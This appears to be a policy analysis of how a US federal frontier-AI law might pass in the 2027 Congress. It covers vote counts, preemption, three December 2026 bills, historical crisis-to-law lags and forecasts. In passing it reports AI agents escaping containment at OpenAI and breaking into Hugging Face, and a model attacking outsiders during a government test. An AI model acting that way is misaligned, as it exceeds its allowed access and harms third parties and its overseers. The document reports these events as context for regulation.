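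Many states had already adopted special electricity terms for very large customers, as the bill asked them to consider, and more were doing so. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, quotes analysts who thought the bill would "largely reinforce" this change. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, saw the bill as a useful sign of bipartisan support but expected it to have a limited direct effect.

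Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who sponsored the Senate version, tried to pass it quickly on September 17, but another senator blocked it. On September 30 it failed to advance in a 57–43 vote, short of the 60 votes it needed. Only four Democrats supported it, according to *U.S. Senate tanks bill meant to shield Americans* (Boudreaux, 2026).

Democrats dismissed the bill as little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, said it did nothing meaningful about rising costs. His own bill would require large AI companies to pay for the grid equipment they need. His objection was reasonable, but Democrats also had an electoral reason to deny Husted a success. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who was running against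 Husted in Ohio and later defeated him, was calling him "the face of data centers".

When reporters asked House Republicans how they would address concerns about AI, some pointed to this bill, according to Gold. Warnings from AI researchers had made safety an urgent subject in Congress that week, but the bill contained nothing about AI safety. These members responded to a fear of AI with a bill about electricity, the reverse of what people expect when they hope that opposition to data centers will lead to rules on models.

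### Is the backlash really about AI?

One interpretation of the backlash is that people oppose data centers as a proxy for AI. Someone worried about losing their job to AI can't vote on how a company trains its models, but they can vote against data centers or for a candidate who promises to stop them. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that people's concerns included anger at the power of technology companies. In her view, the midterms gave them a tangible way to fight back.

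The best evidence that opposition to data centers goes beyond local complaints is that few opponents know of one nearby. In a poll described in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home. The same poll found that 49% of Americans supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one. Local complaints alone would hardly explain why so many people want to stop construction in places they may never visit. Concerns about noise and water also don't easily explain why data centers are less welcome than nuclear plants.

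Few opponents in Gallup's poll brought up AI, which counts against the idea that opposition to data centers is a proxy for opposition to AI. The poll may understate concern about AI, because people asked about a data center "in your area" are likely to think of local effects. People can also object to the water and power use partly because they see little value in AI. Still, if AI were the main reason for their opposition, more of them would probably have mentioned it.

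Companies might instead end the backlash by paying for their power or building elsewhere. Clarksville voters approved the financing for a project that came with an agreement for payments in place of taxes. A company could also pay for new power lines, recycle its water or choose a site far from homes. The industry would then keep building, and states would have better rules on electricity and land but none on models. Opponents of nuclear power similarly won state moratoriums on new plants, but states couldn't regulate reactor safety.

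Covering the power bills would leave most of the opposition in place, however. In Gallup's data, 73% of people who worry about the cost and supply of energy oppose a local data center, but so do 65% of those who don't. Worry about the environment makes a much larger difference, with 78% opposed among the worried and 52% among the rest. Some of the industry is also reluctant to pay. Data center companies objected even to the mild Ratepayer Protection Act after late changes, according to *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* (Davidson, 2026).

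Building elsewhere also gets harder as more states restrict construction. A developer can easily replace a site in Piqua but would have much more trouble replacing Texas, where one site under construction, meant mostly to serve Anthropic, is designed to use 6,400 megawatts. If several large states refused data centers at once, companies might seek a deal in Congress like the one the airlines got in 1990, but that deal could leave out AI models entirely.

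Each reading is probably right about some opponents. Moving a proposed data center may satisfy someone who lives beside the site, but it won't satisfy someone who fears for their job. The polls can't neatly separate the two groups, but responses to Gallup suggest that local and environmental concerns are more common.

Opponents of data centers don't all want the federal government to act. Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found in July that most voters didn't want one nearby but didn't want Congress to get involved. This is a problem for treating opposition to data centers as a proxy for support for AI regulation, since people can be angry about data centers and still prefer to leave them to their county.

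Americans support rules on AI when pollsters ask about them directly. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Polls in Iowa and Ohio before the midterms also found voters putting AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, according to Stanciuc. Rules for AI models are therefore popular without the data center fight, but they still need voters who care enough to punish a politician for voting against them, as Piqua's voters did over a data center.

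A policy entrepreneur would have to connect the two demands. A governor negotiating with an AI company over a moratorium could ask for independent tests of its models as well as money for the grid. The company might well agree, because testing costs far less than being unable to finish a data center. But few of the people at the council meetings had demanded tests, and the company could offer to pay more for power lines instead.

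## What any AI bill must get past in Washington

A disaster or a protest movement can put an AI bill on the agenda, but it doesn't change how many votes the bill needs. From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers of Congress. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but not in the Senate, and they are well short of the votes needed to override a veto by President Trump.

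### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents who sit with them (Stevenson, *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*). They had 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 after a recount in Minnesota (Commander, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, 2026). Louisiana will fill the last two House seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

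| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

The last column assumes that every Democrat votes in favor, and each one who doesn't means one more Republican is needed. Republican absences can make an override easier, because it takes two-thirds of those voting. If 20 House Republicans stayed home, 277 votes would be enough, and 260 Democrats would need 17 Republicans instead of 30. Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes however many senators turn up, so a Republican's absence there has the same effect as a no vote. Staying away from an override vote could suit members who don't want to vote against either their president or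 a popular safety bill. Kahn suspected that some opponents of environmental rules missed votes after disasters for a similar reason.

Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but they probably won't. Chuck Schumer kept his post as their leader on December 1 against a challenger who wanted to abolish the rule, and he has refused to commit either way, according to Mesa, in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Even without the filibuster, the president could still veto a bill.

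At least four Republican senators want some kind of AI law. Ted Cruz and John Thune negotiated the September draft, Josh Hawley has a testing bill with a Democrat, and John Kennedy wants companies to be able to switch their AI off. Getting all four to vote for the same text would be hard, since Cruz and Thune's draft would have overridden state laws and Kennedy's bill does very little else. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit in the ideological centre. A dozen would also be enough to override a veto in the Senate, but only if they were willing to defy a president of their own party.

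The House is further from an override. At least five House Republicans sponsored or co-sponsored frontier AI bills in 2026. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin sponsored the FRONTIER Act in July, and Celeste Maloy of Utah sponsored the SAFE AI Act. Nathaniel Moran of Texas co-sponsored a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Even if all five are in the new House and vote to override, Democrats will need at least 23 more votes.

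The change of majority will help supporters of a strong bill most in committee. Maria Cantwell, who objected to the September draft's weak standards, is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she published six principles for governing frontier AI, covering catastrophic risks and other harms, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Cruz could still filibuster a bill he disliked, but he could no longer keep it from a committee vote.

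### Whether Trump would sign

In September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, then hosted the companies that signed the voluntary accord. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

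These statements are consistent if "guardrails" means promises like those in the accord and "regulation" means rules that companies must obey. He was also speaking to foreigners in the second statement, and may have had their laws in mind as much as a bill in Congress. Either way, he has given supporters of mandatory standards little reason to expect him to sign such a bill.

Trump's record is more mixed. He signed the Take It Down Act and the 2020 aircraft safety reforms, which were part of a spending bill. In June 2026 his administration forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. He seems to object less to government control of AI when his own officials exercise it. He might therefore be more willing to accept emergency powers for a commerce secretary, whom he can fire, than standards that a court could enforce against his wishes.

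Trump could also let a bill become law without endorsing it. If a president neither signs nor vetoes a bill within ten days, not counting Sundays, it becomes law as long as Congress is in session. If Congress has adjourned and can't receive a veto message, the bill dies instead, which is called a pocket veto. Supporters would therefore risk a pocket veto if they left a vote until the last days of a Congress.

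Without a disaster, Trump looks more likely to veto any strong stand-alone AI bill than to sign it. Democrats may send him one anyway. The congressional scholar Philip Wallach told Stevenson that he expected them to pass some popular proposals knowing that Trump would veto them, to show voters what the party would do after the 2028 election. An AI bill could serve that purpose without becoming binding law.

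### The bargain over state laws

Much of the industry and the White House has long wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, makes the best case for this in a draft statute. He argues that a growing patchwork of rules on how developers design, train and release models burdens interstate commerce, fragments safety practices and hurts start-ups and open-source projects most. His draft would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to apply their ordinary consumer protection and criminal law. The burden is still small because the three state frontier laws are so similar, but the argument will get stronger if the next few states pass different ones.

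The first serious attempt to block state AI laws offered states almost nothing in exchange. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year halt on enforcing those laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions that aren't really about the budget. The Commerce Committee therefore made the halt a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, and governors from both parties also objected.

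On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt. The vote was a less decisive rejection of preemption than the margin suggests. A compromise between Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn had collapsed shortly before, the provision was certain to lose, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

House Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened some states' broadband funding, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state ones. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act that month.

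Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a better trade in June 2026. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, possibly including all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, large developers would have faced audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A 30-day violation could have cost a developer $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

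The draft also covered near misses better than the state laws do. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm. The draft would have authorised $100 million a year through 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*.

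Even so, many people who wanted a federal law opposed the trade. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it overrode so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Preemption also lost the bill votes on the right. Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

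On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the bill would have preempted new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI. The September talks in the Senate then stalled, partly over preemption.

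By December the leading bills had dropped preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The election explains much of the shift, since the party that mostly opposes preemption will soon decide which bills come to a vote. The sponsors had also seen two versions of a deal that included preemption lose more allies than they gained. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who co-wrote the SAFE AI Act, calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy stresses that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

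Dropping preemption makes a bill harder to pass. The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors. Trahan's revision has none so far, though she is still talking to Obernolte. The bills also no longer contain the one thing Trump has repeatedly asked Congress for. Supporters may have to restore some preemption to get 60 Senate votes or the president's signature, perhaps by overriding only state rules that duplicate the federal ones. Smith thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws, which seems right if Democrats keep their current position.

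### The three bills of December 2026

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who does the work and how much discretion officials have.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat |
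| Stage | Revised House bill | Senate bill announced December 3 | House discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How the government can stop a release | Power to block dangerous models | Must approve each advanced model first | Sets safety standards; commerce secretary can block |
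| Republican sponsor | None | None | Maloy |

**Who tests** affects how far the results can be trusted. Under the June draft, CAISI would have licensed the independent organisations, which could give the regulator some power over lenient auditors. But private auditors would still depend on developers for business. Using government evaluators would avoid that dependence, but the government would have to hire people whom the same developers can pay much more.

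A power to block a model works differently from a licence when officials are slow or unsure. If testers disagree about whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous virus, MONITOR keeps it unreleased until officials approve it, while FRONTIER, which sets no binding federal safety standards, lets the developer release it unless officials step in. American drug law worked like FRONTIER until the thalidomide reforms of 1962.

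A rule that applies only at release would have come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. SAFE would require companies to test a model before deploying it internally and before releasing it. The July version of FRONTIER would have let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict models in internal use, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Neither measure would remove the danger completely, because an agent can also attack outsiders during an official test, as Claude Mythos 5 did at Britain's AI Security Institute.

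SAFE also goes further than any other bill on **liability**. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so Hugging Face would have had a much clearer claim against OpenAI. The state frontier laws don't give third parties this claim. SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

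They consider SAFE's **start date** its biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Trump's successor would therefore enforce rules written mostly by Trump's officials.

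None of these bills is likely to pass before it expires with the current Congress in early January. This matters less than usual, because the new Congress will be friendlier to all three.

### Would regulation cost the lead over China?

Trump's condition for accepting guardrails is also the most common argument against a federal law. American rules don't bind Chinese developers. If testing and paperwork slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals, China could get the most powerful systems first, leaving the United States without much influence over how anyone uses AI.

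How serious this is depends on whether a rule delays releases or slows development. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each new model has to wait a month for testing. If they keep doing research during the wait, their lead at release falls to five months and stays there. If a rule instead makes their research 10% slower, they lose 1.2 months every year, and the six-month lead is gone in five years.

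A licence like MONITOR's mostly causes the first kind of loss, and disclosure rules like California's cause hardly any. SAFE's limits on capability growth could cause the second kind. So could long tests before internal use, because developers use their newest models for research. Supporters of those limits might answer that nobody should race towards systems they can't control, but they can't also claim that the limits would cause no loss. They would have a stronger case if China accepted similar limits.

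Supporters of milder rules can reply, with good reason, that such rules can help the United States keep its lead. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Houchin, the Indiana Republican who sponsored the July bill, said of innovation and guardrails that "both are necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". An American lead does little good if a rival can steal the model, and security rules make theft harder. A serious accident could also set the industry back much further than a month of testing would.

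China also regulates AI. Since 2023, it has generally required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering chatbots to the public. Its example shows that a country can require approval before launch and still have a competitive industry. The rules are largely about political content, though, so they don't prove that China would restrain dangerous capabilities.

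The China objection is therefore a strong argument against a pause or a limit on research and a much weaker one against audits, incident reports or a short review before release, though opponents often use it against all of them.

### Riding on a bill that has to pass

Supporters of an AI law could avoid some of these obstacles by adding it to a must-pass bill, one that Congress can't easily do without. The usual choices are the defence authorisation, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades, and the bills that fund the government. The combined bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, but most senators want it to pass for other reasons, and a president who vetoes it also blocks military pay rises or shuts down federal agencies.

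Congress has already enacted an AI law over Trump's veto by including it in a defence bill. He vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects online platforms from lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The bill included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal research and provided for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act placed no duties on developers, so hardly anyone fought over it. Trump also had less than three weeks left in office, and Republicans will have more reason to fear him in 2027.

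Opponents of regulation can use must-pass bills too, and both attempts to halt state AI laws in 2025 relied on them. A few committee and party leaders usually settle the final text in private, and any of them may demand that a disputed provision be dropped. From January, Democrats will lead those negotiations in both chambers. They could probably get incident reporting or money for CAISI into a defence bill. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would be a much bigger demand, and Republicans might delay the whole bill rather than accept it.

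Budget reconciliation is a poor alternative. It needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but rules on testing models would almost certainly fall outside what it allows, and Trump could veto the result.

### How three states did it without a disaster

No disaster preceded the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all passed before the containment failures of summer 2026 became public. California's law grew out of a stronger bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener got through the legislature in 2024. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and exposed them to lawsuits if they did not. Much of the industry fought it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

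Newsom then asked a group of experts to study the subject. They recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener wrote much of that into SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in other states after SB 1047 also focused more on transparency and less on liability.

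This looks like a fourth pathway, ordinary legislative work, in which a persistent sponsor loses, learns what opponents will tolerate and returns with a milder bill. There was some outside pressure, since researchers had warned about catastrophic risks for years and the public had been using ChatGPT since 2022. But no single event forced the legislatures to act, and no mass movement demanded these particular laws.

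Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states, and none had an obstacle like the Senate filibuster. The Carnegie comparison also covered a similar bill in Michigan, where each party controlled one chamber. Michigan still has no such law. One failed bill is weak evidence, but Washington in 2027 will be more like Michigan than California.

Congress has also done plenty of ordinary work on AI. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft before the summer's incidents. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). From January, House leaders who support AI legislation will have more control over whether such bills reach the floor.

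Without a crisis, the federal bill with the best chance is probably one that copies what the states require. Developers are complying with most of those requirements, the China objection barely applies, and four Republican senators could vote for it with little political risk. Democrats might refuse to use their majority to pass something so modest, especially if Trump wanted the bill to override state laws in return.

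## How fast, how strong and how lasting: the pathways compared

A crisis could push Congress to pass a law stronger than the state laws, but probably not quickly. Nine of the federal statutes in the table below followed a clearly dated event, and the president signed them a median of 19 months after it.

The table gives lags to the nearest half month, counted from the accident or, for dangers that emerged slowly, from when the country learned of them. The starting point is the *Washington Post* article for thalidomide, the first federal emergency for Love Canal, and the Westfield case for deepfakes.

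| Event | Pathway | Months to a binding rule | Draft ready beforehand? | Organised group? | Did the rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | Crisis | 2.5 (statute) | No bill, but an agency rule | No | Yes |
| Colgan Air, 2009 | Crisis | 17.5 (statute) | An unfinished agency rule | Victims' families | Yes |
| Sexual deepfakes, 2023 | Crisis | 19 (statute) | State laws | Victims and parents | Yes, so far |
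| Second 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Crisis | 21.5 (statute) | No | Victims' families | Yes |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Crisis | 22.5 (statute) | State and local laws | Unions and environmentalists | Yes |
| Grand Canyon, 1956 | Crisis | 26 (statute) | A study under way | No | Yes |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Crisis | 12 (agency orders) | No | No | Mostly |
| West, Texas, 2013 | Crisis | 45 (agency rule) | In part | Campaigners | No |
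| Thalidomide, 1962 | Near miss | 3 (statute) | A Senate bill | No | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Near miss | 15 (statute on emergency plans) | The agency was preparing a rule | Antinuclear movement | Weakened in 1987 |
| Browns Ferry, 1975 | Near miss | 68 (agency rule) | No | Some nuclear critics | Yes, with exemptions |
| Torrance, 2015 | Near miss | None; voluntary agreement | No | Residents | No rule |
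| Love Canal, 1978 | Backlash | 28 (statute) | No | Residents | Yes, though its tax lapsed for years |
| California nuclear moratorium, 1976 | Backlash | No single event | A ballot measure | Antinuclear movement | Yes |
| Airport noise, 1990 | Backlash | No single event | About 400 local rules | Residents and airlines | Yes |

Only two of the nine statutes passed within a year, one after thalidomide and the other after September 11. Senator Kefauver already had a drug bill when the thalidomide story broke, and after September 11 opponents gave in because the public was so frightened. Having a draft ready probably helps, but nine cases are too few to separate its effect from the effect of fear.

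The lags also depend on which event one counts from, and Congress looks faster when the count starts from a later one. The Federal Aviation Act came 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision but only three months after the collision over Maryland. Superfund took 28 months from the first emergency at Love Canal and about seven from the leaked chromosome study. The chemical accident section of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments came 13 months after the Phillips explosion in Texas, or almost six years after Bhopal.

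### Strength and survival

Crises led to the strongest rules, including new agencies with power over a whole industry. Near misses mostly led an existing regulator to tighten its requirements. That option is largely unavailable for frontier AI, which has no such federal regulator. Backlash mostly limited where companies could build or made them pay for damage. The main exception was the airport noise law, which changed the aircraft themselves.

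All nine statutes are still in force in some form. Repealing a statute usually takes as many votes as passing it, and the people it protects may fight to keep it. Congress can still let one lapse, as it did in 2023 with the antiterrorism programme for chemical plants. Agency rules have a more mixed record. The Fukushima orders lasted, perhaps because the industry had helped to design them, but each new administration rewrote the West rule.

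### What AI could do by the time a law passed

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If Congress took as long as it did after Bhopal:

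22.5 months ÷ 3.6 months per doubling = 6.25 doublings

2^6.25 ≈ 76

The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Seventy-six times that is about 2,050 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. If Congress moved as fast as it did after September 11, the horizon would grow to only about 44 hours by the time it acted.

This calculation assumes a steady trend, which may be wrong in either direction. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up, so progress could speed up further. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind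 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Others doubt that the measure reflects real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. The gap with OpenAI's data also widened between June and October.

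Time-horizon estimates also have statistical problems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for the models. Today's best models are well past that range, so the correction matters more for measuring past progress than for forecasts.

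The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of up to 10% would put Bhopal's lag between 5.7 and 6.9 doublings. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

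In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. If an accident that month had led to a law in November 2026, legislators would have been responding to a model that could do an hour's work while companies were selling models that could do a day's work or more. A delayed start date would widen this gap, because the time horizon would double another five times in the 18 months before most of the SAFE Act took effect.

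Congress could write a law that stays useful as AI advances by requiring audits and incident reports regardless of a model's capabilities, and by letting an agency update the tests. To stop a later administration from gutting the tests, as happened to the West rule, Congress could require testing and set a minimum standard in the statute, leaving only the details to the agency.

### The disasters nobody remembers

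The table can't show how likely a disaster is to produce a law, because many of its cases are famous partly for the laws that followed. Anyone who looks for an accident behind each safety statute will usually find one, but accidents that led to no law are much harder to recall.

A fairer study would choose its events before looking at what followed. A researcher could list every American industrial or transport accident since 1970 that killed at least ten people, then record what Congress and the agencies did within five years. The study would also need to cover periods without such accidents, since Congress sometimes passes safety laws then too.

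Suppose the list had 60 accidents, and nine of them (15%) were followed by a statute within five years. If Congress also passed such a statute in 10% of comparable periods without an accident, the accidents raised the chance by only five percentage points. A historian who looked only at the nine statutes would find an accident before each one and might conclude that accidents nearly always lead to statutes.

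Near misses are harder to sample because the public hears only about the ones that someone reports. A researcher would need a regulator's complete records, and even those can omit events, as the Army's records did near Reagan airport.

The closest thing to a fair comparison is *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection on how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), cites an extensive literature on crises as a spur to regulation but calls its own examples only "arguably crisis-driven". Because the book starts from crises and then examines what governments did, it can include weak responses. According to the publisher's description, the responses range from "cosmetically masking inaction" to tighter standards.

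Comparing countries also helps to separate the effect of an event from the effect of politics. IRGC (2018), a risk governance organisation, published slides on the project that list case studies of American, German, French and Japanese responses to nuclear accidents. After Fukushima, for example, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept most of its reactors. Both countries were responding to the same accident, so their politics, institutions and energy needs must explain the difference. But the book covers only major crises, so it can't be used to estimate the odds that a medium-sized accident or a near miss would lead to regulation.

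The AI events of 2026 avoid part of this problem, since people were watching them before anyone knew whether a law would follow. The Minab strike, the summer's containment failures, the Binance theft and the autumn cyberattacks have so far produced no federal AI statute. That is weaker evidence against the crisis and near-miss pathways than it seems, because none of these events is more than about ten months old, and only two of the nine statutes had passed that soon after their events. It is too early for a study to count them as failures, but leaving them out would overstate how quickly Congress acts.

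### How the pathways combine

Few of the laws in the table came from a single pathway. Unions and environmental groups had won right-to-know laws in several states before Bhopal, and Kefauver had been investigating drug companies for more than two years before the American public heard of Frances Kelsey. In these cases, pressure and drafting came before the event, which mostly determined when Congress voted.

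The lag between a disaster and a law may overstate how much the disaster sped up the law. The collisions of 1958 may have brought the aviation law forward by less than a year, since the Eisenhower White House had planned to send Congress its bill in January 1959. A disaster would make much more difference to a bill that opponents could otherwise block indefinitely, as they are now blocking strong AI bills.

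Much of the preparation for an AI law is done. Three states have laws that Congress could copy, and three major bills are already before it. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, dates from autumn 2025, as Knapp notes, well before the agents escaped at OpenAI. Opposition to data centers probably helped Democrats win the chambers that will consider these bills. But at least four Republican senators and the president still need a reason to accept a strong bill soon, and a disaster could give them one.

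The date of a disaster would matter a great deal. The next Congress ends in early January 2029, so with a typical 19-month lag, a disaster after about the beginning of June 2027 would lead to a law only under the following Congress and a new president, and sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills. A later disaster could still produce a law in time if Congress moved as quickly as it did on thalidomide, but supporters would have to agree on one text, and they are still divided over who should test models and what happens to state laws.

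### What forecasters expected

Forecasts of a federal AI law vary widely, partly because they cover different laws. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers only 2026, stood at 21% early that summer, with 820 forecasters. A copy of the question on Manifold, a betting site, was at 26% around May. To count, a statute or order must impose a new duty on a private developer or deployer, such as a mandatory risk assessment or incident report, and the duty must apply because of a model's general capabilities. A federal copy of SB 53 would almost certainly count, but a chatbot law for children would not.

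The reverse may be true of Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, a listing of a market on the exchange Kalshi. The market stood at 32% around March 2026. Under its rules, a law counts if it forbids language-model products, limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses or restricts their trade across borders. A ban on AI companions for minors could qualify, but a law that only required developers to publish safety plans would not. The higher price is therefore not evidence that traders expected frontier regulation.

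The price in Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* fell sharply in the spring. The market requires a signed bill with at least one of several listed provisions, such as a ban on creating or releasing specific AI systems. The price was 27 cents on April 25, or roughly a 27% chance (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*). It was 13 cents on May 30 (Miller, 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*) and 9 cents around June 3 (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). Traders had only about $12,500 in visible orders on April 25, so a few small bets could have moved the price.

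The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters how likely it was that, by the end of 2025, a federal law would pass that "substantively regulates or authorizes regulation" of AI systems or of how companies develop them. It did not treat the Take It Down Act as regulation of AI systems. With 25 days left, its *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 1%, and no qualifying law passed.

A longer-range Metaculus question covers any "federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" before January 20, 2029, when Trump's term ends. The forecast was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 25% by October, according to a Metaculus page by the user sandman (2025). Those forecasts predate the containment failures, the Democratic victories and the three December bills, so the chance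 is probably higher now. But the question also counts agency rules and executive orders, which don't need 60 senators, so a statute alone must be less likely than a "yes".
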